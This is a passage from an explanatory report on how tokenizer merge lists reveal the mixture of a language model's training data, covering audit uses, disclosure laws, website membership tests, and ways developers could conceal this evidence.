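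A record from Meta of the tokenizer's training text would settle the question. Without one, anyone could run an inexpensive test by training a SentencePiece tokenizer on RedPajama in the reported proportions, with Llama's settings, and applying the linear program to it. If the program returned about 82 percent web pages and 4.5 percent books, the gap would have a cause other than the method, whereas a result like the published estimate would point to an error in the method. A more direct test of the estimate would be to train another tokenizer on the inferred mixture and check which of the two merge lists is closer to Llama's.

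### What developers state about tokenizer data

Other researchers have assumed that a tokenizer and its model are trained on the same data. In their work on membership inference, Tong and colleagues list the tokenizers of Llama, Gemini, GPT-3, Nemotron and DeepSeek as trained on each model's pretraining data. For Llama, they cite the paper by Touvron and colleagues, which doesn't support the entry. Its paragraph on the tokenizer describes the use of BPE and SentencePiece, the splitting of numbers into single digits and the treatment of unknown characters, but not the text from which the tokenizer learned its merges.

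The GPT-3 entry is only partly right, as a footnote in the same table shows. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI trained on WebText, and WebText was only one of the collections in GPT-3's pretraining data. This overlap may be enough for membership inference but not for estimating proportions, because one collection can have a very different mixture from the whole.

A tokenizer's training text can differ greatly from the model's pretraining data, as it appears to in Llama 3. Meta reported that "more than 5%" of the model's pretraining data was high-quality non-English text. The estimated non-English share of the text used to learn the added merges is 48.5%, and even a large error in that estimate would leave a wide gap. Hayase and colleagues suggest that a mismatch may also explain "glitch tokens", which make some models behave erratically. A string may have been common enough in the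 tokenizer's text to become a token, but the model rarely saw that token in training.

### Tokenizers that outlast their models

Developers often keep a tokenizer for several generations of models or adopt another developer's. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 uses the same one as Llama. Several later open models, including Pythia, OLMo and DCLM, use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer. For these later models, the estimate describes text assembled for an earlier model. Companies also often design a tokenizer with future models in mind, so the estimate can reflect data intended for a later model.

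Gemma's tokenizer is a subset of the one Google made for Gemini, its larger model family, so the text it was trained on was presumably chosen to suit Gemini. That text is estimated to be only 45.7 percent English, although Google described Gemma's own training data as "primarily-English". Hayase and colleagues think Google made the tokenizer by shortening Gemini's merge list, in which case the estimate would also apply to Gemini's tokenizer.

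Hayase's 2026 dissertation reprints the estimates for the same ten tokenizers and adds none. Zhang and colleagues have since run the linear program on SmolLM's tokenizer, as a comparison for their own method. Many other tokenizers could be analyzed. In a separate chapter on text generation, Hayase lists gpt-oss (a model OpenAI released for download), Llama 4, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 among the models with byte-level BPE tokenizers, which avoid the problem with character-level merges. Gemma 3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 use neither of the two common formats, so they might need more preparation.

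Before running the program on any of them, an investigator should compare the merge list with older published ones. Such a comparison showed that the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3 are OpenAI's. Without it, an investigator who analyzed the first 30,000 would have mistaken an estimate of OpenAI's training text for an estimate of Meta's.

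## What tokenizer evidence can do for outside audits

An outside auditor can use the linear program to test a claim about training data with a merge list, reference samples and an ordinary computer, without the developer's help or access to the model. Hayase and colleagues hope that such work will support audits for safety, copyright and bias, but auditors can use the method to answer only some of their questions in these areas.

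Tokenizer evidence is most useful for checking broad claims about languages and code. If a company said that half of its tokenizer's training text was not English, an estimate of 3 percent non-English text would be strong evidence against the claim, since even badly matched reference samples produced typical errors of under two percentage points. Comparisons between two tokenizers from the same company may be even more reliable. A poor reference sample tends to distort both estimates in the same direction, so it is unlikely to explain a rise in non-English text as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

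Audits for bias often depend on small shares of the training data, which the method estimates badly. But an auditor can check directly whether a tokenizer puts Hungarian speakers at a disadvantage by counting the tokens in the same text in Hungarian and in English, since more tokens mean higher costs and slower answers.

The linear program can't show how much text a developer used, because its inequalities compare rates, which are the same for ten copies of a text as for one. The ties deep in SentencePiece merge lists may offer a way to infer the amount, but Hayase and colleagues left that to future work. A merge list also can't show what the developer added after finalizing the tokenizer, such as the example conversations that turn a model into an assistant. Identifying a particular book takes a different kind of test, because an estimate that 15 percent of the text resembles books doesn't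 show which books were included.

### When a developer's figure and the estimate disagree

Suppose a developer states that 5 percent of its data is non-English, and the linear program estimates 30 percent. The auditor first has to find out which data the statement describes. If it describes the model's pretraining data, both figures may be right, because the developer may have trained the tokenizer on different text, as seems to have happened with Llama 3. The auditor also has to check whether the developer took the tokenizer from an older model or another company.

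Suppose the developer confirms that the 5 percent describes the tokenizer's own training text. The two figures may still measure different things, but an innocent explanation has to account for the size of the gap. Leaving code aside, the ratio of non-English to English text is 5 to 95 in the developer's statement and 30 to 70 in the estimate, which is about eight times higher.

Repetition could explain part of the gap, because the developer may have counted each document once but repeated the non-English ones so that the tokenizer would cover those languages better. A difference in units could explain more of it, because the method measures bytes and the developer may have counted characters. Each Hindi letter takes three bytes, so if the developer also included its Hindi text three times, 5 characters of Hindi for every 95 of English would become 45 bytes for every 95, or 32 percent of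 the total. For Spanish or Dutch, character and byte counts are nearly the same, so repetition would have to explain almost the whole gap.

A count in tokens is a less likely explanation, because non-English tokens would then have to average eight times as many bytes as English ones, or more than 30 bytes each.

The auditor also has to rule out mistakes in the analysis. The merge list may contain rules that BPE never learned, or the auditor may have split the text into words differently from the developer. A large body of text that fits none of the categories could have inflated the non-English share. To check for such mistakes, the auditor can repeat the estimate with reference samples from other sources. The auditor can also train a tokenizer on the stated mixture, with the developer's settings, and see whether the program recovers that mixture.

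The auditor would need to finish these checks before having good evidence that the statement is false. But the gap would justify a question to the developer much earlier about what text it used to train the tokenizer, which the developer could answer in a sentence.

### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

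For text, the European Commission (2025) offers three size bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000. Providers also describe the types of content in general terms. In the summary for its Apertus 1.5 models, Swiss AI (2026) selected the highest band, reported 17 trillion tokens and described the text as public datasets "derived mainly from web documents".

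The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers must also list the large public datasets they used and the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped. Smaller companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The FAQ mentions no requirement to state how much of the data is code or in each language, and explains that the Commission weighed transparency against trade secrets. The domain lists could still make tokenizer estimates more accurate, because an auditor could collect reference samples from the same sites as the developer.

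California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets since January 2026. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. The law doesn't require developers to give proportions and sets no penalty of its own.

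The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than either law because it covers the mix of languages and of domains, but it is voluntary.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the summary requirement since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission also announced a complaint tool for individuals and businesses and a separate one for whistleblowers (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

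Training summaries may not be an early priority for the office. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it would probably look at issues such as safety and security first. An official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. A tokenizer estimate would also rarely contradict a summary that gives no proportions. It might help in a clearer case, such as when a company lists only English sources but its tokenizer's merges point to a large share of Russian.

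### Evidence about particular websites

Copyright holders usually want to know whether a developer used their work. Tong and colleagues tested how well a tokenizer can be used to detect this for whole websites. They took 4,133 sites from C4, a collection of English web pages, and trained a target tokenizer on a random half of them. They also trained 96 comparison tokenizers. For each site, they looked for tokens that appeared only in comparison tokenizers trained on that site, or only in those trained without it, and checked which group the target resembled.

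Jain and colleagues used the same benchmark but measured how much of a site's text the target tokenizer encodes with tokens that few of the comparison tokenizers have. They then subtracted the amount expected if the site had not been in the training text. The method needed at most 20 comparison tokenizers.

Both papers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen site from the training text scores higher than a randomly chosen site from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They also report how many of the training sites the test finds when the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1 percent of the other sites.

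| Evidence used | AUC, 80,000 tokens | Sites found | AUC, 200,000 tokens | Sites found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge order (Tong and colleagues) | 0.493 | 1.1% | 0.495 | 0.9% |
| Distinctive tokens (Tong and colleagues) | 0.693 | 26.8% | 0.771 | 34.6% |
| Rare tokens (Jain and colleagues) | 0.750 | 23.5% | 0.875 | 36.8% |

*"Sites found" is the share of training sites detected at a 1 percent false-positive rate.*

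Merge order did no better than guessing, as Jain and colleagues' model of BPE predicts. Larger vocabularies reveal more because they have room for more rare strings. But the rise in AUC from 0.771 to 0.875 makes less difference to an accusation than one might expect, because at the strict threshold the newer test finds only 2.2 percentage points more of the training sites, and with the smaller vocabulary it finds fewer.

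An accusation's reliability also depends on what share of the tested sites were in the training text. Suppose an auditor applies the best test to 10,000 sites. If half of them were in the training text, the test would correctly flag 1,840 sites and wrongly flag 50, so about 97 percent of the accusations would be right. If only 100 were, it would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag 99, so nearly three in four accusations would be wrong. In both cases the test would miss 63 percent of the sites the developer used, so a negative result doesn't clear the developer.

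Owners of large sites have better odds. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, Tong and colleagues identified 62.5 percent of the training sites that had 800 to 1,200 pages, but only 29.2 percent of those with fewer than 400. These results also depend on favourable conditions, since the researchers drew their comparison text from the same collection as the target tokenizer's training text and knew how the tokenizer was trained. An auditor of a commercial tokenizer would have to guess at both, so the real false-positive rate could be well above 1 percent.

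A single strange token can be informative without any statistics. Tong and colleagues point to "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's tokenizers that comes from a Reddit user's data. The token is good evidence that the training text contained many copies of that string, though it doesn't show which pages they came from.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) applies similar reasoning to spam. The vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models has more than 1,600 Chinese tokens longer than two characters, and some of them are phrases from pornography or online gambling sites. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to label such tokens, using their literal meaning and search results. They also developed a way to estimate, from a few representative tokens, how much of a Chinese corpus is polluted. They checked this method on open datasets such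 as mC4, where they put the polluted share at 2 to 3 percent, and then applied it to GPT-4o. They acknowledge that they have no true figure for GPT-4o to compare their estimate with.

The tokens are stronger evidence than the estimated percentage. They show that spam phrases were common in the tokenizer's text, which broad categories such as "Chinese" would hide. But GPT-4o couldn't explain some of these tokens when the researchers asked, possibly because OpenAI removed much of the spam before training the model. If so, the vocabulary would overstate how much spam the pretraining data contained.

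### Whether developers could remove the evidence

Researchers can also infer properties of training data from a model's outputs. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) estimated, for example, the share of female patients in the data used to fine-tune medical chatbots. However, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer can shift such estimates by training the model further. Further training doesn't alter a tokenizer's merge list, so a developer who wanted to hide the mixture would have to change how it publishes or uses the tokenizer.

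An auditor can rebuild a deleted merge list from the vocabulary if the vocabulary is still in its original order. Applying all the earlier merges to a token's bytes leaves the two pieces that BPE joined to make it. Hayase and colleagues also considered partial shuffling. A developer can safely reorder neighbouring merges that don't affect one another, but an auditor can treat each such group as a single step, since every pair in it was still more frequent than the pairs in the next group.

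A more effective defence is to stop using merges to encode text. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, tested two ways of doing so. The first reads each word from left to right and always takes the longest token available. The second finds the split with the fewest tokens. With their example vocabulary, "quantize" becomes "quanti", "z" and "e" under the first method and "quant" and "ize" under the second. Neither method uses the order of tokens in the vocabulary. They encoded prompts with both methods for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model trained with ordinary BPE encoding, without retraining it.

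| Encoding | ARC | MMLU | German to English | Czech to English | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard merges | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Left to right | 0.903 | 0.705 | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.863 | 0.678 | 0.494 | 0.633 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled merges | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 |

*Higher is better. ARC and MMLU are multiple-choice tests. The translation scores measure accuracy of meaning, and the last column measures similarity to human writing.*

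Left-to-right encoding improved the multiple-choice and writing scores and slightly lowered the German score. The Czech score fell more, and neither method did better there than randomly shuffled merges. The results come from a single model, and Sawada and Goyal caution that they might not hold for languages with little training data. A developer starting a new model could presumably avoid most of the drop in scores by using the same encoding during training.

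Developers could publish a working tokenizer without its merge order, and customers could still use it to count tokens. The developers would also have to renumber the tokens, because tokens are usually numbered in the order they were created. For a downloadable model, that means rearranging the matching entries in its weights, which wouldn't change the model's behavior. Renumbering would also stop the rival method by Zhang and colleagues from working, because it estimates frequencies from token numbers.

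However, an unordered vocabulary would still contain the rare tokens that reveal particular websites, so a developer who wants to hide them has to remove them. When Tong and colleagues deleted every token that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text, the AUC of their test fell from 0.771 to 0.717, while the average English token became only 0.5 percent shorter. Jain and colleagues adapted their test to this defence and still reached an AUC of about 0.76. Lowering that to about 0.59 took more aggressive pruning, which removed roughly 115,000 tokens.

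Hayase and colleagues see the information that the merge list leaks as a way to hold developers to account. Sawada and Goyal regard the list as a security weakness, though they accept that their advice doesn't suit settings where transparency matters more. Tong and colleagues want tokenizers that protect privacy better.

The two sides are partly talking about different information. The share of Hindi or code in a training set doesn't identify anyone, so the main reason to hide it is commercial. A rare token, however, may come from one person's username or one small website. A developer could reduce this privacy risk by pruning rare tokens and still publish the merges in order. Pruning would mostly affect the end of the list, and the estimates for commercial tokenizers used only the first 30,000 merges. Hiding the order while keeping the rare tokens would protect the company's data mixture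 but still expose the people and websites in its data.
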